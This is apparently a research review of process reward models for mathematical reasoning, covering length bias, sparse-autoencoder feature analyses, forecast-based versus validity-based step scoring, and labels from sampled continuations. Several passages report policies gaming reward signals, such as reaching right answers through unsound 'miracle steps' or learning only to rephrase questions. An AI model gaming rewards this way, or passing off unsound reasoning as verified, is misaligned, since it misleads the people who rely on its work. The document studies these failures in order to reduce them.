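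When *c* is low, the formula rewards high-scoring steps for the feature it is meant to correct for. With *c* = 1.1, which generally worked well, *r* − *c* is always negative, so a higher bias estimate *s* lowers the score. For a step with *r* = 0.95, raising *s* from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the first term from −0.045 to −0.060. But with *c* = 0.7, which worked best for one solver, the same change raises the term from 0.075 to 0.100. The length penalty would hardly offset this increase, because at the strength that worked best it subtracts only 0.01 per 100 tokens.

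### Why another test found almost no effect

In the edit tests by Tiwari and colleagues, by contrast, adding words barely changed the scores. The changes for Qwen's PRM clustered so tightly around zero that at most a few percent of its scores can have risen by 0.1 or more.

The choice of model does not fully explain the disagreement, because both teams tested Qwen's PRM. Before correction, the solutions it chose averaged 440 tokens, the same average as for the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained. After correction, they averaged 274.

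The plot in *CoLD* shows scores for individual steps, while Tiwari and colleagues compared scores for whole solutions, using the lowest step score as the solution's score for Qwen's PRM. If longer wording raises every step score except the lowest, the solution's score stays the same. This difference can't be the whole explanation either, because the Best-of-16 tests in *CoLD* also used the lowest step score.

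Best-of-N can, however, turn a tiny bias into a strong preference. If an original solution scores 0.981 and its longer copy 0.983, best-of-N will select the copy every time, even though the scores barely differ. But Tiwari and colleagues measured a slightly negative average change, so their kind of edit should have favoured the shorter version.

That leaves the edits as the most likely explanation. Tiwari and colleagues added words but never duplicated a step. If duplication raises scores and ordinary wordiness doesn't, both results could be right. Reporting the change in score separately for duplicated and rewritten steps would test this. Until then, the evidence for Qwen's PRM supports a bias that can change the ranking of solutions with similar scores, but not one that greatly raises the scores of wordy errors.

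A general language model used as a judge showed the opposite pattern. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade about 595,000 steps from PRM800K. For steps of up to 200 characters, the share it accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than the share human annotators had marked right. For longer steps, it was about 30 points lower.

These are natural steps rather than controlled edits, and longer steps tend to come later in a solution. The judge accepted only 59.9% of steps in the last fifth of each solution, though annotators marked 92.1% of the steps there as correct. It was slightly too lenient in the first fifth. Some of the apparent penalty for length may therefore be due to the steps' later position.

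### Layout features in Qwen's PRM

Edits show whether a property of the text changes the score, but not how the PRM processes it. To study that, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Each number is hard to interpret alone because it contributes to many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert these numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the original numbers from that list. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active to work out what it responds to.

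Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used this method to investigate why Qwen's PRM seemed to help some policies and not others. At each step, they sampled five continuations and kept the one the PRM scored highest. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks for four standard mathematics models, for example from 40% to 54.6% for Mathstral on MATH500. The table shows the results for three reasoning models, which write out a long exploratory train of thought before answering.

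| Policy | OlympiadBench (%) | MATH500 (%) | MinervaMath (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Eight of the nine results fell, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The ninth rose by 17.5 points, the largest change for any of the seven policies. That rise conflicts with Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that PRM guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models.

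They propose that the PRM relies on superficial features when it scores text from these models. To look for such features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the PRM's 28 layers and analysed layer 15, where it had 32,768 features. For each feature, they compared its average activity per token on text from the two kinds of policy:

preference = activity on reasoning-model text / (activity on reasoning-model text + activity on standard text)

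They kept features with a preference above 0.7, meaning the feature is at least 2.3 times as active on text from reasoning models. Fifty features passed this test consistently across many pairs of models and benchmarks. Ten responded to mathematical content or phrasing, including one active on words such as "remainder" and "slope". The other 40 responded to whitespace, punctuation, unusual characters and similar layout details.

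The 80% figure therefore means 40 of 50 features, or about 0.1% of the features in that layer, not 80% of the features that determine the PRM's scores. Dontsov and colleagues call the 50 "reasoning features" only because they are more active on text from reasoning models.

This selection would favour layout features even in a PRM that judged mathematics perfectly. Both kinds of policy worked on the same sets of problems, so a feature for fractions or slopes should be about equally active on text from both and not be selected. The selected features are those that distinguish the two kinds of text, and layout is one of the most obvious differences.

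Evidence from ordinary language models supports this concern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) selected features by contrasting reasoning text with other text, then inserted a few associated words or phrases into passages that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the selected features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A high share of superficial features may therefore come from the selection method rather than a peculiarity of Qwen's PRM.

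Dontsov and colleagues also used linear models to predict the PRM's scores from each layer's activations. For standard policies, the predictions were poor in the early layers and improved only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, they explained over 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. Early layers have done little processing, so this fits the idea that superficial features predict the score, though the PRM does not necessarily use those features. For instance, if a reasoning model's short asides are nearly always harmless, a linear model could predict their high scores from early-layer information about their form, even if later layers still checked the content.

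The lost accuracy could also come from reduced exploration, without any layout bias. Reasoning models often try an idea, find that it fails and return to an earlier point. Validity scores favour safe restatements over risky attempts, so choosing the highest-scoring step at every blank line may suppress the exploration these models depend on. To distinguish the explanations, researchers could change only the whitespace and punctuation in reasoning-model text, then check whether the scores and the chosen steps change.

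### Features that are active on overrated steps

Song and colleagues, whose paper includes the impossible inequality that a PRM scored 0.973, went further and altered features inside the PRM. They began with a causal diagram in which *X* is the reasoning, *Y* is the score, and *Z* is a property unrelated to correctness, such as a stock phrase. In the diagram, *X* affects *Y* because correct reasoning should raise the score. *Z* affects *X* because such phrases shape what policies write, and it also affects *Y* directly because annotators and labelling programs favour them.

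In this diagram, *Z* is a confounder: it makes reasoning and score go together even where the reasoning has earned nothing. The standard remedy, called backdoor adjustment, averages over the values of *Z*:

adjusted score = Σ (score of *X* if *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*), summed over all values *z*

Suppose a step would score 0.97 with a stock phrase and 0.87 without it, and 30% of all steps contain the phrase. The step's adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.90, whether or not it contains the phrase.

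To find *Z*, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two PRMs, Math-Shepherd's and Qwen's. They labelled steps from beam searches as overrated if they were mathematically wrong but scored high, and put all other steps in a second group. For each feature, they then computed

*t* = (mean activity on overrated steps − mean activity on other steps) / standard error of the difference

and selected features with *t* above 4 or below −4. To score a step, they set the selected features to a range of values seen in the data, rebuilt the activations each time and let the PRM finish its calculation. The adjusted score is the average of the results, weighted by how common each value is.

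Using adjusted scores in beam search improved accuracy for all six combinations of PRM and policy. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. Altering the selected features lowered the scores of overrated steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

### Does style cause the overrating?

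The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a feature that accompanies a behaviour may have little effect on it, or even the opposite effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in ordinary language models. When this changed the output, predictions based on correlation got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while those based on the model's measured sensitivity to small changes were right in 91% to 97%. Song and colleagues chose their features by correlation, but the drop in scores shows that, as a group, those features do affect the PRM's output.

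Song and colleagues do not show that the features represent style. They plot how active some of them are without identifying the text that activates them. Their comparison group also includes all the correct steps, so a feature could pass the test by responding to difficult algebra, where policies make more mistakes, rather than to wording. Comparing overrated steps with wrong steps that the PRM scored low would have isolated the overrating better.

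Features that are *less* active on overrated steps can also pass the test, and some of these may be error detectors that failed to activate. Setting such a feature to its usual range of values would raise its activity on an overrated step and lower the score, just as removing a bonus for style would. The adjustment may therefore have produced the same results partly by adding a missing error signal.

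The effect is also small. A drop of 0.04 takes 0.973 to about 0.93, which still passes any ordinary cut-off. If a wrong step should score near zero, the selected features explain only about 4% of the excess in this case. A drop of this size can still change the result of a beam search when the candidates have similar scores, as in the tests of length. But Song and colleagues give no accuracy figures for random features, so some of the improvement might come simply from averaging several altered runs of the PRM.

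### Solutions that resemble each other

PRMs may also give higher scores to familiar ways of reasoning. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that PRMs had selected with unselected answers, all from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy. It measured how strongly each answer engaged the weights of a reference language model, then how similar these patterns were between answers to mathematics and programming problems.

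| Mathematics answers | Programming answers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | Unselected | 26.75 |
| Selected by PRM | Unselected | 29.07 |
| Unselected | Selected by PRM | 29.42 |
| Selected by PRM | Selected by PRM | 30.95 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns. They show, for example, that responses in which the policy rethinks its work can score higher. But selection raises similarity even when only one side is selected. If the increases from selecting each side alone simply added up, selecting both would give 31.74, slightly more than the measured 30.95. The PRMs therefore seem to choose generally more typical answers rather than ones that share a special pattern.

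Typical answers are often right, which is why majority voting works. A PRM could therefore produce the same table just by choosing more correct answers. The measurements also compare answers with each other rather than with the PRMs' training data, so they don't show that the preferred patterns were common in that data. A better test would hold correctness fixed by checking whether a PRM scores typical wrong solutions higher than unusual wrong ones.

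## Do PRMs credit a step because the right answer is likely to follow?

Some PRMs do, and those built to forecast success do so by design. Suppose a policy solves the shirt problem by writing "20% of the original $50 is $10, so the price was 40 + 10 = 50." The answer is right, but the policy needed the original price to calculate the discount, so the step assumes the answer it is supposed to find. A PRM that forecasts success should still score the step near 1, since the policy only has to copy out the answer. If the policy would otherwise have solved the problem 70% of the time, the step also counts as progress, because it raises the chance of success by about 0.30.

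The circular argument for $48 has the same form but ends in a wrong answer. A score that measures validity should be low for both versions, but a score that depends on the answer should be low only for $48. Zhang and colleagues provide data for a rougher version of this comparison, using errors that policies made on their own.

### Errors behind right answers

They took the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer despite an error, and measured how often each PRM located the error. Their two PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, averaged 53.9% and 58.1%. Of the nine others, eight averaged under 30%, and the ninth, which they also trained, on PRM800K, averaged 38.2%.

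These averages give equal weight to four sets of problems, although the grade-school set contains only seven of the 521 solutions. Much of the 27.8% for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM comes from locating the error in four of those seven. Across all 521 solutions, it located 16.5% of the errors, while Zhang and colleagues' two PRMs located 55.7% and 65.6%.

Most of these PRMs also miss errors in solutions with wrong answers, so a low figure does not show that the right answer made the PRM miss the error. The table compares published accuracies for the two groups on the competition set MATH, which has 500 flawed solutions with wrong answers and 94 with right ones. The comparison assumes that both sets of figures use the same criterion for counting an error as located.

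| PRM | Errors located when the answer is wrong (%) | Errors located when the answer is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 7B | 47 | 27 |
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | 21 | 10 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 19 | 13 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | 48 | 50 |
| Qwen's PRM, 7B | 68 | 68 |

The first two PRMs, which predict success, detect errors about half as often when the final answer is right, but a right answer makes almost no difference to the last two, which measure validity. If errors were subtler in solutions with right answers, the last two should have missed more of them as well. This is fairly good evidence that the likely final answer affects some PRMs' step scores.

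The pattern is weaker on Olympiad-level problems, where the forecasting PRMs find few errors whether the final answer is right or wrong. Skywork's rate of finding errors falls only from 19% when the answer is wrong to 14% when it is right on OlympiadBench, and from 14% to 13% on Omni-MATH. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM also finds fewer errors on OlympiadBench when the answer is right, with its rate falling from 58% to 48%.

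Some PRMs make the opposite error and reject sound reasoning. In *FAPO*, a paper on penalising unsound solutions during training, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM caught most of the flawed solutions but also flagged many sound ones. Models that did this often flagged trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

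### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also found that Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and both versions of EurusPRM each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much smaller for Qwen's PRMs. Since the final step usually states the answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first four PRMs have shifted from judging the process towards judging the outcome.

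An accurate forecast would produce this pattern in a wrong solution. In the shirt example, the success probability falls to 0 when the policy answers $48, so the last score is the lowest. In a right solution, the forecast should end near 1, and a minimum at the last step would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' result supports the view that these PRMs forecast answers, but it doesn't show how well, because it doesn't separate right solutions from wrong ones.

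If developers rank solutions by their lowest step score, and a solution's final answer has the lowest score, that score alone determines the solution's rank. The PRM then works much like an outcome reward model.

For PRMs trained on the success of sampled continuations, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better in Best-of-N than the product or the minimum. Each score from such a PRM forecasts whether the final answer will be right, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Suppose a correct solution starts by restating the problem, and its three steps score 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00. The product is 0.67, and a second restatement scored at 0.70 would lower it to 0.47 without making the answer any less certain. The product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or language models.

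### What Best-of-N leaves out

Best-of-N tests count only final answers, so a PRM can score higher by accepting unsound reasoning. Suppose the circular solution is the only one of eight candidates to reach the correct answer of $50. A PRM that rejects it will choose a wrong answer and lose the point. In such cases, developers who use this test to choose between PRMs will tend to favour the one that accepts the circular solution.

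Reward models with similar best-of-N scores can also differ greatly in how well they detect errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model chose right answers 68.9% of the time, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for their PRM of the same size. On *ProcessBench*, the outcome model's average F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3.

However, a PRM can do well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues' smaller PRM had the best average on both among PRMs of its size, because finding errors usually helps to reject wrong answers. The tests conflict only when an unsound solution has a right answer or a sound one is marked wrong.

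Sampling more solutions does not remove the problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares accuracy judged by final answers with accuracy judged by reading the solutions. The gap between the two persisted across different numbers of samples. On AIME contest problems, it was larger for general language models than for models specialised in mathematics.

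### Miracle steps

When problems are hard, solutions with right answers often contain unsound steps. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 18.8% of the right-answer solutions to MATH problems, 32.2% of those to OlympiadBench problems, and over half of those to Omni-MATH problems. The rate for grade-school problems was much lower. Ding and colleagues used a language model to judge right-answer solutions from three policies and found flaws in 20–40% of them. When they trained a policy on final answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

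Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied how policies reach right answers through unsound reasoning in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on final answers, and four annotators sorted its solutions that had right answers but unsound reasoning into six kinds. The most common error was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. "Miracle steps", in which the right expression appears without a derivation, made up 21 of the 131 cases.

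In one example, the task was to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation for all positive integers *n*. The policy tried two pairs and rejected both. It then proposed *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, tested them only at *n* = 1, and concluded that they were the only solution. That conclusion is correct, but the policy's work doesn't establish it.

In other cases, the policy reached the right answer by coincidence. One problem gave the position of a point after six rounds of a three-part transformation and asked where it started. The policy mistook each part for a full round, so it reversed only two rounds. Its answer was still right because every two rounds return the point to its starting position.

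Yuan and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come partly from memory. They had the policy model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely attempts. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where the model had reached the right answer through other unsound reasoning. Allowing 64 attempts makes this a lenient test, and the researchers acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation. But the difference fits the idea that the model can reach some answers without its written reasoning.

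A PRM adapted from a language model might recognise the same answers and therefore credit a miracle step. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but they found that a PRM was poor at identifying unsound solutions that reach the right answer, with an F1 of 0.38. A general language model given descriptions of the six faults reached 0.55.

Newer and larger models make these errors too. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the small policy had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning, and gave these problems to models available in September 2025. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates apply to problems chosen to provoke such errors, and o4-mini's solutions were hard to assess because they were very short.

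### Does a rubric help?

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues reward the reasoning according to a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the scheme, which awards points for things like checking conditions and linking each step to the next. A small model then learns to mark whole solutions out of 10. This model identified solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning with an F1 of 0.69, although 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

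Training a policy on these marks instead of final answers improved its results on the 2024 AIME problems. With 1,024 samples per problem, the share of problems with at least one solution that was both right and judged sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one right answer, sound or not, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to more detailed solutions.

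Human labels suggest a smaller improvement in how often right answers come from sound reasoning. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 38% of right-answer solutions (152 of 403) from the policy trained on final answers and 33% (153 of 457) from the policy trained on rubrics. Sampling error could explain that difference. The counts of miracle steps exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they omit the errors that the rubric failed to catch. Training on rubrics seems to help a policy find more sound solutions and make fewer blatant jumps, but many of its right answers still come from unsound reasoning.

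### The case for crediting likely success

A search benefits from knowing which partial solution the policy is most likely to finish correctly. Extending a valid step in a hopeless direction wastes computing time, while a flawed step may lead the policy to an answer that it can then check. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model only to predict whether the final answer will be right. On four American school contests, this model guided DeepSeek's reasoning models better than existing PRMs did.

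Setlur and colleagues combine a forecast with progress:

step reward = success probability under the policy + *α* × progress under the prover

Here *α* is the weight given to progress, and the prover is the separate model that continues the solution. In reinforcement learning, using the policy as its own prover would add nothing, because standard training on final answers already credits steps for that progress.

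Beam search with this reward was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient. Using it as a training reward raised accuracy by over 7% compared with the outcome model, and the policy learned about six times as fast. A weaker prover sometimes worked best. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover gave better guidance than a 27-billion-parameter one, presumably because the smaller model failed more often after bad steps.

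These experiments also show that a step can score highly without helping to solve the problem. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps for the probability that a strong prover would succeed from there, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the rephrased problem, so these steps scored highly. A reward for progress gives them no credit because they don't raise the probability of success.

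Rewarding progress does not solve the problem of miracle steps, though. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, a line that states the right answer without any derivation gets a progress score of about 0.98, the most any step could get. Setlur and colleagues measured success by final answers, so we cannot tell from their results whether their method encourages such lines.

Conditional Reward Modeling, the method that Zhang, Shan and colleagues used to stop policies from repeating themselves, has a similar limitation. Its PRM's estimates of *h*, the chance that a step makes the first error, combine to give the chance that the solution is still on course after step *t*:

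*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

The reward for step *t*, log(1 − *h*(*t*)), therefore equals log *S*(*t*) − log *S*(*t* − 1). This is progress on a logarithmic scale, and the rewards for all the steps add up to the logarithm of the forecast for the whole solution.

Here, a step counts as an error if the solution can no longer reach the right answer after it, so a solution with a right answer contains no errors. Training on such a solution pushes *h* towards 0 at every step, including any circular ones, so the method credits unsound steps in right-answer solutions by design.

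The method works well for finding answers. In beam search with 100 samples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, it reached 64.1% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM and 60.7% for an outcome reward model. It still needs information about individual steps. Removing the part of the training that locates the first error reduced Best-of-128 accuracy for a smaller policy from 56.6% to 38.2%.

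*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* keeps validity and prospects apart. Its model, BiRM, has one output for the correctness of the steps so far, *g*, and another for the chance of success, *h* (not the *h* of Conditional Reward Modeling). A language model labels the steps for the first output, and the results of continuations supply labels for the second. The final score is

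*f* = *g* + *βh*

where *β* sets the weight of the forecast. The table gives Best-of-512 results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

| What the model scores | MATH-500 (%) | Gaokao2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness so far | 58.4 | 47.3 |
| Chance of success (Math-Shepherd) | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Both (BiRM) | 63.4 | 50.4 |

BiRM, which combines the correctness and forecasting signals, beat either one alone, so the two signals seem to contain different information. On *PRMBench*, the correctness model detected errors better in early steps and the forecasting model did better in later ones, while BiRM beat both throughout.

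Adding the outputs still lets good prospects make up for bad reasoning. With *β* = 1, a circular step with *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 1 would score the same as a step with *g* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.4. But because the outputs are separate, a developer could reject any step with a low *g* and use *h* only to rank the rest. The paper's Best-of-N and search tests score only final answers, so they would not show the benefit of this.

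### When the credit is a mistake

Scoring a step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer is the right design for a search that only needs to find an answer, provided the scores are accurate for the policy used in the search. It is a mistake when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof or a worked example for students. It is also a mistake for a developer to present such a score as a judgment of whether the step is valid, even if the score always predicts success accurately.

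A forecast can help locate some invalid steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows a wrong solution whose score stays level through two correct steps and drops sharply at the third, where the error occurs. Step 3 of the original shirt solution would cause such a drop. The circular step for $50 would raise the forecast instead, so looking for drops cannot catch it.

Finding errors of that kind requires step labels that do not depend on the final answer. Xie and colleagues instruct their model judge to decide whether a step is correct even if later reasoning reaches the right answer. Gan and colleagues conclude from their *ProcessBench* results that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

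Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because rewarding a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning makes the policy more likely to reason that way again. Ding and colleagues tried penalising such solutions as heavily as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems improved more slowly at first than with ordinary training, but ended up higher. When a policy can rarely produce a sound solution, it may still learn something useful from an unsound one.

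Their compromise gives a sound success a reward of 1, an unsound success 0 and a wrong answer −1. Because training compares each solution with its group's average, unsound successes earn credit while wrong answers outnumber sound successes, and lose it once sound successes outnumber wrong answers. The credit is therefore temporary, but the scheme depends on a judge that can distinguish sound successes from unsound ones.

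Giving credit to circular steps can make a PRM worse at predicting whether the right answer will follow. Its training labels depend on known answers, but it doesn't have the answer when it scores a new problem. Unless it can work out the price of the shirt, it has no basis for scoring "the original $50" above "the original $48". If most circular steps in its training data led to right answers, it may learn to score circular steps highly in general. Its score for the $48 version would then be too high, both as a rating of the reasoning and as a forecast of a right answer.

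## What do labels from sampled continuations teach a PRM to reward?

Labels from sampled continuations teach a PRM to reward steps from which one particular model can still reach the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of labelling to avoid the cost of having people judge each step. The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to value a position by playing it out many times. The paper defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer.

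### From continuations to labels

For each step of a solution, a program gives a language model, the completer, the problem and everything written up to and including that step. The completer writes *N* continuations, and the program compares their final answers with the known one. If *K* of them match, then

soft label = *K*/*N*

hard label = 1 if *K* ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Wang, Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with *N* = 8 and labelled about 440,000 solutions. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, which work with ordinary language-model training code.

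The choice of label changes what the PRM learns to predict. Let *q* be the chance that one continuation from a step succeeds. With cross-entropy loss, the best score for a step is its average label. That average is *q* for soft labels, but for hard labels it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose that 20% of continuations from the wrong step 3 in the shirt example correct the mistake and reach the right answer. The probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83, so the step's hard label is usually "right". A PRM that fitted its labels perfectly would score the step 0.83 if trained on hard labels and 0.20 if trained on soft ones.

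On hard problems, the opposite mistake happens, and a valid step gets the label "wrong" because every sampled continuation fails. If continuations from the step succeed only 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Sampling more continuations makes this mistake rarer but makes an invalid step more likely to get the label "correct".

| Continuations per step | Wrong step labelled right (*q* = 0.2) | Valid step labelled wrong (*q* = 0.1) |
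|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |

Wang, Li and colleagues saw this trade-off when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama completer, hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at *N* = 4. Agreement fell as *N* grew, which they attributed to false positives, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels.

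### How a wrong step earns a good label

Self-correction is the best-documented way that wrong steps come to be labelled correct. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) show a completer, the model that writes the continuations, repairing an obvious error and reaching the right answer. When they sampled continuations from 1,000 human-labelled steps in PRM800K, some of the steps that people had marked wrong still led to the right answer at least once.

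*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) measures how well models recover from planted errors. For models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the success rate fell by 78.1 points on average, so at most 22% of their continuations succeeded after the error. At a 22% success rate, sampling eight continuations per step would still give 86% of these wrong steps a hard label of "right", because one successful continuation is enough to earn that label.

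Models can probably repair some errors more easily than others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that models will recover most often from miscopied numbers, because the correct number still appears earlier in the text. It predicts fewer recoveries from miscalculations, and the fewest when later steps have already reused the wrong result. If so, the labels would most overrate steps whose errors a careful reader would find easiest to spot.

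A completer can also reach the right answer by luck or from memory. If the answer is yes or no, a completer that guesses at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained a completer without the questions it would later label, its labels matched the human ones much less closely, and they concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance. The experiment shows that familiarity with the questions affects the labels, but not that it helps completers reach the right answer after a wrong step. Familiarity may mainly have stopped the completer from failing after valid steps.

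Finally, an error may not affect the result. If a policy divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero, and *x* turns out to be 5, every continuation can succeed. Such an error does not lower the success rate, so more sampling cannot expose it. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for cleaning Monte Carlo labels, describes errors in solutions that reach the right answer as a kind of noise that continuations cannot remove.

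The table lists what each route would teach a PRM. None of these studies trained PRMs on labels from one route at a time, so the entire last column is inference.

| Route | Do wrong steps get good labels this way? | What a PRM would learn to overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Measured | Slips that are easy to repair, and tentative steps in text that often revises itself |
| Luck or memory | Inferred; familiarity is known to affect labels | Unsupported jumps in well-known problems or before easily guessed answers |
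| Harmless error | Observed in examples | Missing justifications and unchecked conditions |

Ding and colleagues tested their PRM on 60 errors from *ProcessBench*, and it caught 15 of 20 miscalculations, 10 of 20 misunderstood concepts and 9 of 20 logical errors. If self-correction had been the main influence on the PRM, it should have missed the miscalculations, which are easy to repair. The result fits the harmless-error explanation better, but 20 cases of each kind are too few to establish a difference. SCAN had also already softened some of the labels that self-correction inflates.

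### What a stronger completer changes

A stronger completer fails less often after valid steps and recovers more often from wrong ones. In the study of planted errors, models above 30 billion parameters lost 41.7 points on average, while smaller ones lost 78.1. The average for the larger models excludes DeepSeek's R1, the only model with no meaningful loss.

Ding and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake by comparing the first step the labels mark wrong with the first error people marked in *ProcessBench*. They used eight continuations per step and recorded how often each completer solved the problem from scratch. Labels that put the error too early came mostly from problems the completer seldom solved. Labels that put the error too late came mostly from problems the model usually solved when the completer was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, but were spread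 more evenly when it was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Overall, 51.8% of the Qwen labels and 56.2% of the Llama labels were noisy.

A larger completer does not always produce better labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers labeled more accurately, but their completers dated from 2023 and may often have failed after valid steps. Xie and colleagues compared newer models on PRM800K steps. Hard labels from a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters were 61.0% accurate, and using one with 32 billion raised this only to 63.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematics reached 65.5%.

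These labels also make PRMs score correct solutions to difficult problems too low. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on hard labels from eight continuations. It accepted 90.2% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 28.0% of those to OlympiadBench problems, where it also located 13.2% of the errors. As with Skywork's PRM, its scores seem partly to reflect the problem's difficulty. This does little harm in Best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same problem.

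### Why the most lenient threshold can win

Using 3 million training examples, Zhang and colleagues varied how many of eight continuations had to succeed before a step was labelled right, from one to seven. Performance fell as this threshold rose, both in Best-of-8 and in locating errors, although a developer might raise it to avoid false positives. They recommend labelling a step wrong only if every continuation fails.

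This is partly because a stricter rule also rejects more valid steps, which are usually the majority. Requiring two successes instead of one lowers the chance of accepting step 3 of the shirt solution from 83% to 50%, but raises the chance of rejecting the valid step on the hard problem from 43% to 81%.

A solution with more steps is also more likely to contain a false negative. Zhang and colleagues drop every step after the first one labelled wrong, so a single false negative marks a sound step as the error and removes all later steps, including any real mistake. If a solution has ten valid steps, and each step gets eight independent continuations with a 50% chance of success, all ten steps are labelled "right" 96% of the time when one success is enough, 70% when the rule requires two, and 1% when it requires four.

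The lenient rule also makes labels depend less on difficulty. With eight continuations, a valid step is labeled correct 94% of the time if *q* is 0.3 and almost always if *q* is 0.5 or more. This is an improvement, because validity should not vary with difficulty, but wrong steps with the same success rates are labeled correct just as often.

Training may tolerate some of these false positives. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tested a PRM trained on labels for whole solutions, and replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". Average F1 on *ProcessBench* fell only from 64.31 to 61.95. A completer's false positives could do more damage, though, because they concentrate on certain kinds of error, and a PRM can learn a pattern more easily than scattered mistakes.

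There is also evidence against the lenient rule. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies PRMs for problems with images, reports that steps labeled correct because of very few successful continuations behave like wrong steps mislabeled as correct, and harm training. This can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' result, because they tested labeling such steps wrong, and a developer could instead leave them out.

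Sun and colleagues instead adjust the threshold to the problem. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the question alone, and label the step right if the ratio exceeds 0.5. In the shirt example, 0.20/0.70 is 0.29, so step 3 is labeled wrong. If the completer solves the hard problem 10% of the time both from scratch and after the valid step, the ratio is 1 and the step is labeled right. This corrects both of the earlier mistakes, provided that the rates are accurate. To make them more accurate, they sample more continuations for harder problems, up to 72 in one test.

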